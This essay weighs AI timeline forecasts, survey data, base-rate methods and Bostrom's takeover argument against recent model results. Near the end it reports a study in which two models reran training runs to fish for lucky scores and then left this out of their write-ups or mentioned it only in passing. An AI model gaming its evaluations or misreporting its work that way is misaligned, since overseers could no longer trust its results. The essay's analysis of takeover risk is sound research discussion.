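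Narayanan and Kapoor see early signs of the same delay with AI. They cite a 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Stringham's *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it* (2026) describes executives who handed out chatbot licences as if access alone would transform their companies. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (2025) cites a widely reported MIT study which claimed that 95 percent of organisations had seen no measurable return on their AI investment. A survey of factory owners in 1900 might have found much the same about electric motors, so we can't tell from the figure whether the returns will be late or never come.

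The argument is strong against forecasts that AI will transform the whole economy in a year or two, but weaker as a reason not to worry. A criminal who uses a model to find security flaws does not have to wait for hospitals and law firms to reorganise. AI companies can also adopt the technology faster than anyone else, and they can use it for their own research without outside customers.

### The fall in AI shares in late 2026

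Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, peaked on 6 October 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq, an American index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 percent. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026) linked the fall to fears that the Democrats' midterm victory would lead to limits on building data centres. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) reported that the index fell another 5.28 percent on 20 November, by which time Nvidia had lost more than 40 percent from its peak. Investors also worried about growing debt and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, who soon returned. The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) put the losses of the seven largest technology companies at more than $4 trillion in six weeks.

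Nvidia's shares fell another 7.8 percent on 4 December, after a report that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets. The Los Angeles Times' *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks* (2026) described the deeper worry that AI may not produce enough profit and productivity to justify the spending on chips and data centres.

Some sceptics thought the AI boom was ending. In mid-November, Marcus (2026) argued in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that AI companies use such similar methods and data that none can keep a lead, so they compete on price and make little profit. Three days later, in *Game over, man?* (2026), he wrote that the bubble seemed finally to have popped. Joseph Brusuelas, an economist quoted in NDTV Profit's *US Stocks Slide On Tech Worries, Weak Payrolls Data*, thought it was "deflating" rather than bursting.

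The size of the fall depends on the starting date. In *AI Bubble Update*, Jared quotes a Wall Street Journal columnist's figures, in which chip companies' shares doubled and then fell 43 percent. That still leaves them about 14 percent above where they started.

History gives investors reason to be nervous. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) covers about 200 booms in technologies that needed a lot of construction. Three in four ended in a bust, and in those busts share prices fell by a median of 58 percent within three years. But a technology can work even when its boom ends in a bust, as bicycles did when British bicycle makers went through one in the 1890s.

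### Falling funding and growing ability

The bicycle makers show why a bust need not mean a technology has failed. The economist Krugman, in *After the Bubble Bursts*, calls AI remarkable but doubts that the companies paying for the data centres will capture enough of its benefits to recover their money. Customers could gain a great deal even if shareholders made a loss. The investor David Cahn described almost this situation on 30 November in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (2026). He expected the crash to get worse but reported that AI had recently become good at designing circuit boards and chips.

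People also talked of an AI winter in the autumn of 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed some users. Over the next year, AI systems solved several of the most famous problems in mathematics, so investors' mood was a poor guide to AI's abilities in that case.

Share prices can fall without a fall in funding. Anthropic raised more than $80 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November, a day before one of the worst falls. Huxiu also found that in earlier slumps investors mostly moved their money from one kind of AI to another. Investment in computer vision companies, for example, once fell by 67 percent, but total private investment in AI never stayed below half its earlier level for long.

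If spending did stop growing, progress would probably slow. Effective compute would then grow about 90-fold in three years instead of about 1,400-fold, according to Genewein and colleagues' figures. Even the lower figure may be too high, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms.

A long slump could do more damage. Cahn points out that software companies survived the downturn of 2022 by cutting staff, whereas AI start-ups have few staff and spend most of their money on computing. They can't cut computing without doing less work. AI's abilities therefore depend partly, but not entirely, on funding, and they would depend on it more now than in the 1990s, when researchers could develop neural networks on cheap machines.

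### Replies to the sceptics

The most common reply to predictions of another AI winter is that today's systems already work. The blogger Fenollosa argues that earlier winters left researchers with mostly useless models, while today's models would stay valuable for decades even if they never improved. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and no earlier AI product had that many users.

This makes it unlikely that AI will disappear, but investors may still not get their money back. The market for expert systems collapsed even though XCON saved its owner tens of millions of dollars a year. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure now covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centres in service, so demand is well ahead of where it was in many past booms. But that revenue would have to grow by 64 percent a year to pay for the data centres that companies have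 committed to over the next two years.

Another reply is that the old failures belong to symbolic AI, but people have promised too much from neural networks as well. Simon expected hand-written rules to reproduce human thought, and nobody now builds leading models that way, so his mistake is not direct evidence about neural networks. The perceptron, however, was a neural network, and Mitchell notes that the networks of the 1980s and 1990s also worked on simple examples and failed on complicated ones. The people who promised self-driving cars by 2020 were relying on modern neural networks.

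Some confident pessimists have also been wrong. Dreyfus was right that symbolic AI would disappoint, but less reliable about particular limits. The MIT researcher Seymour Papert mocked him in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) for arguing that a computer could not be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots have since beaten people at it.

Mitchell's list of optimists includes Shane Legg, who predicted in 2008 that machines would pass the human level in the mid-2020s. Genewein and colleagues don't think current models are general enough to count as AGI, so Legg's date was probably too early. But it was much closer than most readers of Mitchell's paper would have guessed in 2021.

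## What past predictions and base rates show

Both sides choose examples that suit them. Sceptics quote Simon's promises, and people worried about AI quote Rutherford and Wilbur Wright. Larger collections of forecasts are a fairer test because they include predictions that nobody quotes. Some of these collections are now old enough to check.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had found by searching publications since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range.

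The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. But 34 of the 95, or 36 percent, were between 16 and 25 years after the prediction. If people had spread their dates evenly over the following 75 years, only about 13 percent would have fallen in a window of that length. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of the expected death.

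The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern as the rest, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a sign that newer forecasts might repeat the old mistakes. That comparison is weaker than it looks because a prediction fails only when its date passes. A 1970 prediction that AI would arrive in 2050, for example, could not have failed by 2012. So failed predictions will mostly be short-range ones, however good or bad the others are.

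Armstrong and Sotala had a better reason for distrusting the dates. Experts judge well when they get quick feedback, which people who forecast human-level AI rarely get. It is also easier to estimate how long a lot of hard work will take than to predict when someone will have a new idea. One of their examples was the Riemann hypothesis. They thought its age hinted that it was probably not about to be solved, but Claude and Levent Alpöge proved it fourteen years later.

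The paper also concluded that experts' predicted dates were indistinguishable from other people's. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that this finding came from a misread spreadsheet. The column thought to mark experts actually recorded how each person had reached a prediction, and "expert authority" was one of the possible answers. I. J. Good and Hans Moravec, among others, therefore appeared as experts in some rows and non-experts in others. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title and explained that he and Armstrong had misunderstood each other about what the data meant.

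Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who made them:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although the samples are small. Those who had chosen to work on AGI expected it soonest, perhaps because people seldom devote a career to a goal they think is far away. Other AI researchers only slightly favored dates 10 to 25 years ahead, since an even spread of predictions over 75 years would put 20 percent of them in that range.

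A later survey, reported in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), found a difference in the other direction. It put the same question to specialists in AI and robotics and to non-experts who had read an online article about a program that beat professional poker players. The non-experts' median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2039, much earlier than the specialists', according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). However, these readers were hardly typical of the public.

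### How over-optimistic the early researchers were

Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources of many famous AI predictions to help Open Philanthropy, a funder, decide how much to discount new ones. Muehlhauser concluded that the optimism of 1956 to 1973 was real but that people often exaggerate it.

In the most extreme quotation, from a 1970 article in Life magazine, Marvin Minsky promises a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article is unreliable in other ways, since it calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes a robot doing things that, according to one of its builders, the journalist never saw. Minsky later claimed to have shared McCarthy's view that success might take four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981, so it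 may not be what Minsky thought in 1970.

Muehlhauser also defends Simon, who expected people to keep some manual work and face-to-face service even after machines could do any job. Simon thought employers would use machines where the machines had the greatest advantage over people. This makes his economic forecast more modest, but his technical forecast was still wrong by decades.

In 1962 Good guessed that machines would start improving themselves explosively in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for the arrival of an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. The first date was more than forty years too early, and even the late end of the second range was more than twenty years too early.

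A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better idea of what ordinary researchers thought. Asked when machines would reach the level of an adult human, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said between 20 and 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50. No such machine existed in 2022, so nearly three in five were too optimistic, but the largest group was right. The survey is easy to overlook in a collection like Armstrong and Sotala's, because Armstrong reduced any survey to the median expert's date, which gave it the same weight as a single remark by Simon.

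The published dates are also a poor sample because most early papers on AI gave no date, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. In an edited version of the collection, with 65 forecasts, Muehlhauser traced about 70 percent to three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

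Muehlhauser also found only three published forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. The enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mainly about selling expert systems. The collapse of expert systems is therefore evidence of how investors and companies misjudge products, not a second failed prediction that human-level AI was near.

### Surveys of AI researchers since 2012

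Surveys reach people who would never volunteer a date for human-level AI, but it still matters who is asked. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported that the median respondent saw an even chance of human-level AI by about 2040 to 2050. But *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* points out that only 29 of the survey's 170 respondents were among the most cited researchers in AI, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI.

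Katja Grace, who had found the spreadsheet error, began a series of larger surveys in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first. Grace's team wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 people, or 21 percent, replied. The team asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The 2023 round covered six conferences and journals and offered participants $50.

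Another team put a similar question to 296 researchers in 2019, for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

| Survey year | Respondents | Even chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The predicted date hardly moved for six years and then moved 13 years earlier in about one, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. This doesn't fit the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. In 2023, researchers from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as those from the newly added ones, so the wider sample does not explain the shift. The 2019 team also resurveyed some people who had answered in 2016, and their combined date moved later, from 2062 to 2076. *Forecasting AI Progress* says that change may be due to chance because the group was small.

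Small changes in wording affected the answers more than anything that happened between the rounds. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task. The answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2116, 69 years later than for every task, though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The researchers also asked half of the respondents for the year in which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50 percent, and the other half for the chance in particular years. The first group's answers put it 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

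The published date also depends on how the survey answers are analysed. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both steps require judgement.

Only one of the questions is about anything like superintelligence. It asks how soon after high-level machine intelligence there will be machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The median answers were a 10 percent chance within two years and 60 percent within thirty. However, the question defines "vastly better" as vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. A machine no more capable than a person would therefore count if it cost almost nothing to run, although it would fail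 nearly every definition of superintelligence.

In early 2026, a report from the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues), still described the 2023 round as the latest large survey of this kind. It found that forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power had all shifted to earlier dates over five years. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because forecasters read the same news and one another's work.

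The newest expert dates come from a different panel, surveyed in April and May for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel includes AI scientists, economists and others, as well as superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting. The survey defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost.

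The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. People who quote 2050 alone leave out this condition. The experts' median date implies a 50 percent chance by 2050 if the panel ever agrees before 2100, and multiplying that by 80 percent gives only about a 40 percent chance overall.

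### Forecasts that were too cautious

In Grace's 2016 survey, researchers also forecast AI progress on 32 narrower tasks, and Levermore (2023) checked the forecasts six and a half years later. By Levermore's count, the researchers had expected about 9 of the tasks to be feasible by then, and AI had done 10. Their Brier score was 0.21 (lower is better), while always answering 50 percent would have scored 0.25. Their score would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or to happen 1.5 times as fast (0.29).

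The researchers were about right on average, but they erred in both directions. For six of the ten tasks machines had mastered, including writing simple Python code and transcribing speech, the median researcher had predicted an even chance of success only after ten years. Machines had not yet mastered folding laundry, Angry Birds or the strategy game StarCraft on the survey's terms, though the researchers had thought each more likely than not by then. Grace and colleagues counted 15 of 18 tasks with later expected dates in the newer surveys than in 2016.

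The researchers' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In 2016 the median researcher gave AI an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard contest for students, within 35 years, and of proving theorems good enough for the top journals within 50 years, or by 2066. The theorem milestone requires AI to choose its own theorems and prove them routinely, so someone could still dispute whether AI has reached it. But after the proofs of 2026, it would be hard to argue that this milestone is still forty years away.

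The 2023 researchers' predictions about mathematics were little better. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, but AI solved several such problems within about three years of the prediction.

Even people who expect very fast progress have been too cautious about some things. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the forecasts of 421 people, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, with what happened during 2025:

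| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a test of hacking skills | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

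The revenue forecasts were wrong partly because the survey gave people an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure was about $6.4 billion, but even someone who started there and expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

The 2026 panel made a similar mistake almost at once. It forecast the longest 80 percent time horizon, as measured by METR, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published its first estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which was 3.1 hours. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the same institute reports that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three older tests of mathematics,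 general knowledge and reading.

Most of these cases involve tests that a computer can mark, which are also the tasks developers can most easily train models to do. The cases show that we can't assume every forecast about AI is too optimistic just because the early optimists were wrong. We can't work out from them how much sooner to expect a machine that can do everything.

### Davidson's base-rate method

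Forecasters can also ignore opinions and base their estimates on how long people have been trying to build AGI. In 2021, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, developed a method that treats each year as one attempt and lowers the estimated chance of success after every failure.

Suppose the chance in the first year is 1/k. After one failure it falls to 1/(k + 1), after two to 1/(k + 2), and after n failures to 1/(k + n). If k is 2, the chances of failing in the first three years are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. Multiplying them gives a 1/4 chance of three failures in a row, and so a 3/4 chance of at least one success. The same cancelling of fractions works for any numbers. After n years without success, the chance of success within the next m years is:

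m / (k − 1 + n + m)

For the ten years from 2026, m is 10. The value of n is 70 if serious attempts began with the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, or 14 if they began with AlexNet in 2012.

| First-year chance | Start in 1956 | Start in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 in 50 | 8% | 14% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |

The starting date matters a great deal in the top row but hardly at all in the bottom row, where k is 300. With k that high, the initial probability of success is already so low that another 56 years of failure reduce it only a little.

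A first-year chance of 1 in 2 is hard to defend because it implies that the Dartmouth group had a 91 percent chance of success by 1966, which is even more optimistic than Simon's prediction. Davidson therefore used outside evidence, such as how often other ambitious research projects succeed, to choose a more sensible value. He called the result a "semi-informative" prior, meaning a starting estimate that uses some evidence but not much. Grace and colleagues list the date when this prior reaches an even chance of success as later than 2100.

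The method leaves out nearly everything that has happened in AI because it records only whether AGI exists. Its estimate in 2026 is the same whether AI systems are proving famous conjectures or still playing draughts badly. The chance reaches 50 percent when m equals k − 1 + n, so every year without success moves the even-chance date two years later. In the surveys, that date has moved earlier because researchers take partial progress into account. It would be odd to ignore that progress, though researchers may be giving it too much weight.

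### What the historians' revisions change

Someone who doubts the usual history can use a different one in the formula. Thomas Haigh argues that there was only one AI winter, which lasted about two decades. That might seem to matter, because years in which few people tried should perhaps not count as attempts.

| Years counted as attempts | k = 2 | k = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| All years since 1956 | 12% | 2.6% |
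| All years since 1949, when *Giant Brains* came out | 11% | 2.6% |
| Since 1956, without the winters of 1974–80 and 1987–93 | 14% | 2.7% |
| Since 1956, without Haigh's two decades | 16% | 2.8% |
| Only years since 2012 | 40% | 3.1% |

The dispute about the AI winters changes the answer by at most two percentage points. Haigh also found that research continued during the slump, which is a reason to include those years.

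Haigh's claim that "AI" is a brand for loosely related techniques could matter more. If today's neural networks have little in common with symbolic AI, then the failures of symbolic AI are weak evidence about them, and 2012 becomes a more natural place to start the count. Sceptics who insist that AI was never one subject therefore weaken their own argument from its seventy years of failure. But neural networks also date back to the 1950s, so someone could accept Haigh's point and still start the count with the perceptron.

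Choosing to count attempts by calendar year can affect the result more than the choice of starting date. Far more people work on AI now than in 1960, with far better machines. Suppose the next ten years will contain as much research as the previous seventy. If one attempt is the amount of research done in an average past year, each period contains 70 attempts, so n and m are both 70. Even with k at 300, the chance of success by 2036 is then 16 percent, compared with 2.6 percent when counting by calendar year.

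### Why the data can't choose the reference class

Seventy years without AGI are some evidence about k. If k were 2, the chance of failing every year since 1956 would have been 1 in 71, or 1.4 percent. If k were 300, the chance would have been 81 percent, so the record strongly favors 300 over 2. But it barely distinguishes 300 from 3,000, which would have made seventy failures 98 percent likely. The chance of AGI in the next ten years is 2.6 percent if k is 300 and 0.3 percent if k is 3,000, and a government might reasonably act on the first figure and ignore the second.

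To narrow k down further, a forecaster has to look at other technologies and decide which ones resemble AGI. Powered flight and nuclear energy worked, while plenty of other projects never did. The record of AGI can't show which of these it resembles, because it contains no successes to compare with theirs. It also can't show whether expert systems and language models were attempts at the same thing. That depends on what people think the obstacle is, which they already disagreed about before they calculated anything.

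The Riemann hypothesis shows how much can depend on the choice. At the start of 2026, mathematicians had failed to prove it for about 166 years. With k at 2, the formula gives a 0.6 percent chance of a proof that year. Someone who counted only the years since ChatGPT, on the grounds that AI had changed the problem, would have counted four years without a proof and arrived at a 17 percent chance. The second forecast looks better now. But Armstrong and Sotala's other example of an unpredictable problem was P versus NP, a question about the limits of computation. The same reasoning would also have given a 17 percent chance of solving P versus NP, which is still open.

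## Whether the definitions and the history support a conclusion about risk

Base rates and surveys are used to estimate when a very capable machine might arrive. Even someone who knew the date would need other premises to conclude that the machine would be dangerous, and AI's history has little bearing on those premises.

### The argument in numbered premises

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* doesn't set out its argument as a list. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (Fodor, 2018) reconstructs the core of it in four premises:

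1. People are likely to develop a superintelligence within decades or centuries.
2. Some superintelligent agent would probably gain a "decisive strategic advantage", so that no power on Earth could stop it from doing as it pleased.
3. It would then probably take most of the resources in the accessible universe for its own purposes.
4. Those purposes would probably conflict with human values.

To reach a practical conclusion, Fodor adds three more premises: that work on AI safety has some chance of preventing this, that such work is therefore extremely valuable, and that people trying to do the most good should put a large share of their resources into it. Someone could accept the first four premises and still think that nobody yet knows how to help.

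The argument can do without the third premise, because losing control of the Earth would be bad enough. The first premise needs splitting up, because it combines a definition, a claim about the past and a forecast. That gives a slightly different list:

| Premise | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. A superintelligence greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains | Definition |
| 2. Machines have overtaken people at one task after another, and single systems are now good at many tasks | History |
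| 3. People will probably build a machine that meets the definition | History, and an assumption that progress will continue past the human level |
| 4. That machine could outmanoeuvre the companies and governments trying to control it | Partly the definition, mostly neither |
| 5. Its goals would probably conflict with people's | Neither |

If all five are true, people will probably lose control of their future. Suppose someone gives premise 3 a probability of 60 percent, premise 4 a probability of 40 percent if premise 3 is true, and premise 5 a probability of 30 percent if both are true. The chance of disaster is then 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 7 percent. A more sceptical reading of AI's history might halve the probability of premise 3, which would halve the result. A good argument that machines will want what we want might instead cut the probability of premise 5 from 30 percent to 3,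 and the result to 0.7 percent.

Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* objects that a lot has to go "consistently and infallibly wrong" for Bostrom's prediction to come true. Every premise does have to hold, so the conclusion is less likely than any one of them. But "infallibly" is too strong, because no premise in the example is close to certain, and a 7 percent chance of losing control would still be alarming.

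### Three meanings of "intelligence"

Fodor's main complaint is that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three ways. Sometimes it means the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do. Elsewhere it is a single quantity, rather like IQ, or else skill at prediction and planning. Fodor then judges how likely four steps in Bostrom's argument are under each meaning:

| Step | Full range of human abilities | Single quantity | Skill at planning |
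|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid self-improvement | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| All the abilities needed for a takeover | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Absurd goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Goals that never change | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

No column makes all four steps likely, and Fodor considers this fatal to the argument.

In Bostrom's equation for rapid self-improvement, intelligence grows in proportion to its current level. The objection is that this makes sense only if intelligence is one quantity. If it is many separate skills, the equation may not describe anything. A commenter on the essay replied that a machine could improve several skills at once. That seems right if those skills include the ones it uses for AI research, which is close to the condition Chalmers set.

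Fodor also finds it extraordinarily unlikely that a machine able to ponder moral dilemmas, interpret poetry and examine its own desires would still want only to fill the universe with paperclips. The same commenter pointed out that people with a deep grasp of literature and a talent for moral philosophy have sometimes had terrible aims. Fodor is therefore too confident, though the commenter's examples don't show that a machine is likely to have such aims.

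Bostrom's supporters can avoid the charge that they shift between meanings by always using the broad sense, which covers planning because people can plan. They then have to show that a machine with the full range of human abilities could improve itself quickly and would keep its goals. Both claims are harder to show for a broad set of abilities than for a narrow one.

### What the systems of late 2026 can do

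Another shift in meaning, which is easier to miss, is between two senses of "smarter than humans". AI's history supports the claim that machines are superhuman at many tasks, as Stockfish is at chess, but anyone can switch Stockfish off. Premise 4 requires a machine that can outmanoeuvre human institutions.

To outmanoeuvre a government, a machine would have to predict what people will do, win some of them over, get money and computers, and change its plans when they start to fail. Recent results show some of these abilities much more clearly than others.

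The most impressive result is a mathematical proof from September 2026, when a group of about 10,000 OpenAI agents showed that a fluid starting at rest can reach unlimited speed under a smooth outside force. The question had been open for roughly 90 years, and the agents finished 88 hours after the first of them started. If all 10,000 worked the whole time, their combined hours equal 440 years of full-time work by one person. In this one domain, they come close to what Bostrom meant by a collective superintelligence.

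But people directed much of the work, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Staff chose the problems, and asked some groups of agents for a proof and others for a disproof. About 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems and gave them that solution. Staff also used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on. No opponent was trying to stop the agents, and a computer could check their answer. The proof is therefore strong evidence for premise 2 but only weak evidence for premise 4.

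The evidence about AI research is mixed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended research tasks. The model designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions from the results. Claude used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models the harder problem of inventing a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Two newer models also failed to match the human result, although their training data probably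 included the paper.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents had six days to answer the main question of an unpublished paper. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, never fundamentally changed their approach, and in one case stopped with over half the budget unspent. There were only two cases, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers. Still, poor judgement about when to change course would be a serious weakness in a contest with a government, because the government would keep reacting.

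Forecasting bears more directly on premise 4. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, down from 20 points in spring 2025. Wilson (2026) counts the 2026 result as a statistical tie in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The tie is consistent with both Narayanan and Kapoor's view and the expectation of superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the bots to stay level, because they think trained people are already near the limit, while someone who expects superintelligence would expect the bots to pull ahead.

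Models also do badly at some ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. At OpenAI in October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the software that runs finished models.

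| Evidence | Bostrom's 2014 definition | ASI on the Levels of AGI grid | ASI for Genewein and colleagues | US executive order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes proof | Met in one domain | Superhuman at one task | Perhaps met for one problem | Met |
| Choosing experiments (TasteVal) | Clear lead in one part of research | Ahead of 24 experts on eight tasks | Not tested | Met |
| Inventing a training method | Not met | Below the best researchers | Not met | Met |
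| Forecasting | Not met; a tie is not a large lead | About level with professionals | Not met; ten people did as well | Met |
| Epoch AI's real work | Not met | Below an employee's standard | Not met | Met |
| Overall | No | No | No | Yes |

Each definition is about a single system, but the table's rows describe several, and no one system has done everything in it. The table therefore makes AI look more capable than any single system is. Even so, all three of the researchers' definitions lead to the same answer, so the differences between them hardly matter yet.

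By contrast, the executive order applies the name to everything that federal law calls AI. But to justify the name, the text that the Hindustan Times printed describes only frontier systems, which help people achieve "what was previously impossible".

Two tempting arguments fail because they use the government's meaning of "superintelligence" in one premise and Bostrom's in the other. One is that superintelligence is officially here and Bostrom showed that it would escape control, so disaster is close. The other is that superintelligence is here and nothing terrible has happened, so Bostrom was wrong.

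### From ability to power

Bostrom's definition partly supports premise 4, because "virtually all domains" presumably includes strategy and persuasion. But what a machine can do with those abilities also depends on what it has access to, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor want to restrict access.

People may not want to restrict an AI system they find useful. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. In answer to separate questions, the median researcher would give up 30 percent of their team's computing power or 40 percent of its staff. These researchers are enthusiasts and the questions were hypothetical, but people who value a system that much will probably give it wide access without the system having to persuade them.

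Bostrom also thought a single AI project might get far enough ahead to achieve its goals worldwide, and several people doubt this. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same. Brundage reports two earlier doubts. In Bostrom's model, the rate at which a system improves is the effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it, but Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology reliably speeds up its progress. Yoshua Bengio suggested that intelligence might run into a "wall" of exponentially growing complexity, which could explain why whales and elephants aren't superintelligent despite their larger brains. Ten years later Bengio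 signed the Statement on Superintelligence, so he apparently no longer relied on the wall.

These are good reasons to doubt that one machine will suddenly pull ahead of the rest of the world. They count less against a slower loss of control, in which many systems from many companies take over decisions that people used to make.

The history of AI provides little evidence about the risk from superintelligence, because no machine so far has both been more capable than people in all areas and competed with them for power. The history of powerful states may be more relevant, but it is inconclusive. Quillette points out that in 1945 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not conquer the world. On this view, how a machine uses a decisive advantage depends on its goals.

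### From power to conflicting goals

Bostrom starts from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Brundage gives the example of a being as intelligent as Einstein whose only goal is to count blades of grass, which involves no contradiction. This shows that a highly intelligent machine could have terrible goals, but not that it probably would.

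Bostrom's argument that conflict is likely also relies on instrumental convergence and the difficulty of saying exactly what we want. His colleague Stuart Armstrong imagined a machine that is told to keep people safe and happy, and responds by putting everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. That example is less convincing now, since any good chatbot could explain what is wrong with the plan. The remaining worry is that a machine might understand what people want and do something else.

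Owen and Bye saw a small case of this. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until random variation made a useless method look better. Their records show they recognised that this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye couldn't tell whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence, and gaming a score is very different from wanting power. But the case counts against the hope that a machine able to recognise bad behaviour will therefore avoid it.

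Quillette objects that programs have no desires and that people have to put goals into software. This was true of expert systems but is less true of neural networks, which develop behaviors during training that nobody programmed. A machine also doesn't need feelings to pursue a goal, as Quillette grants.

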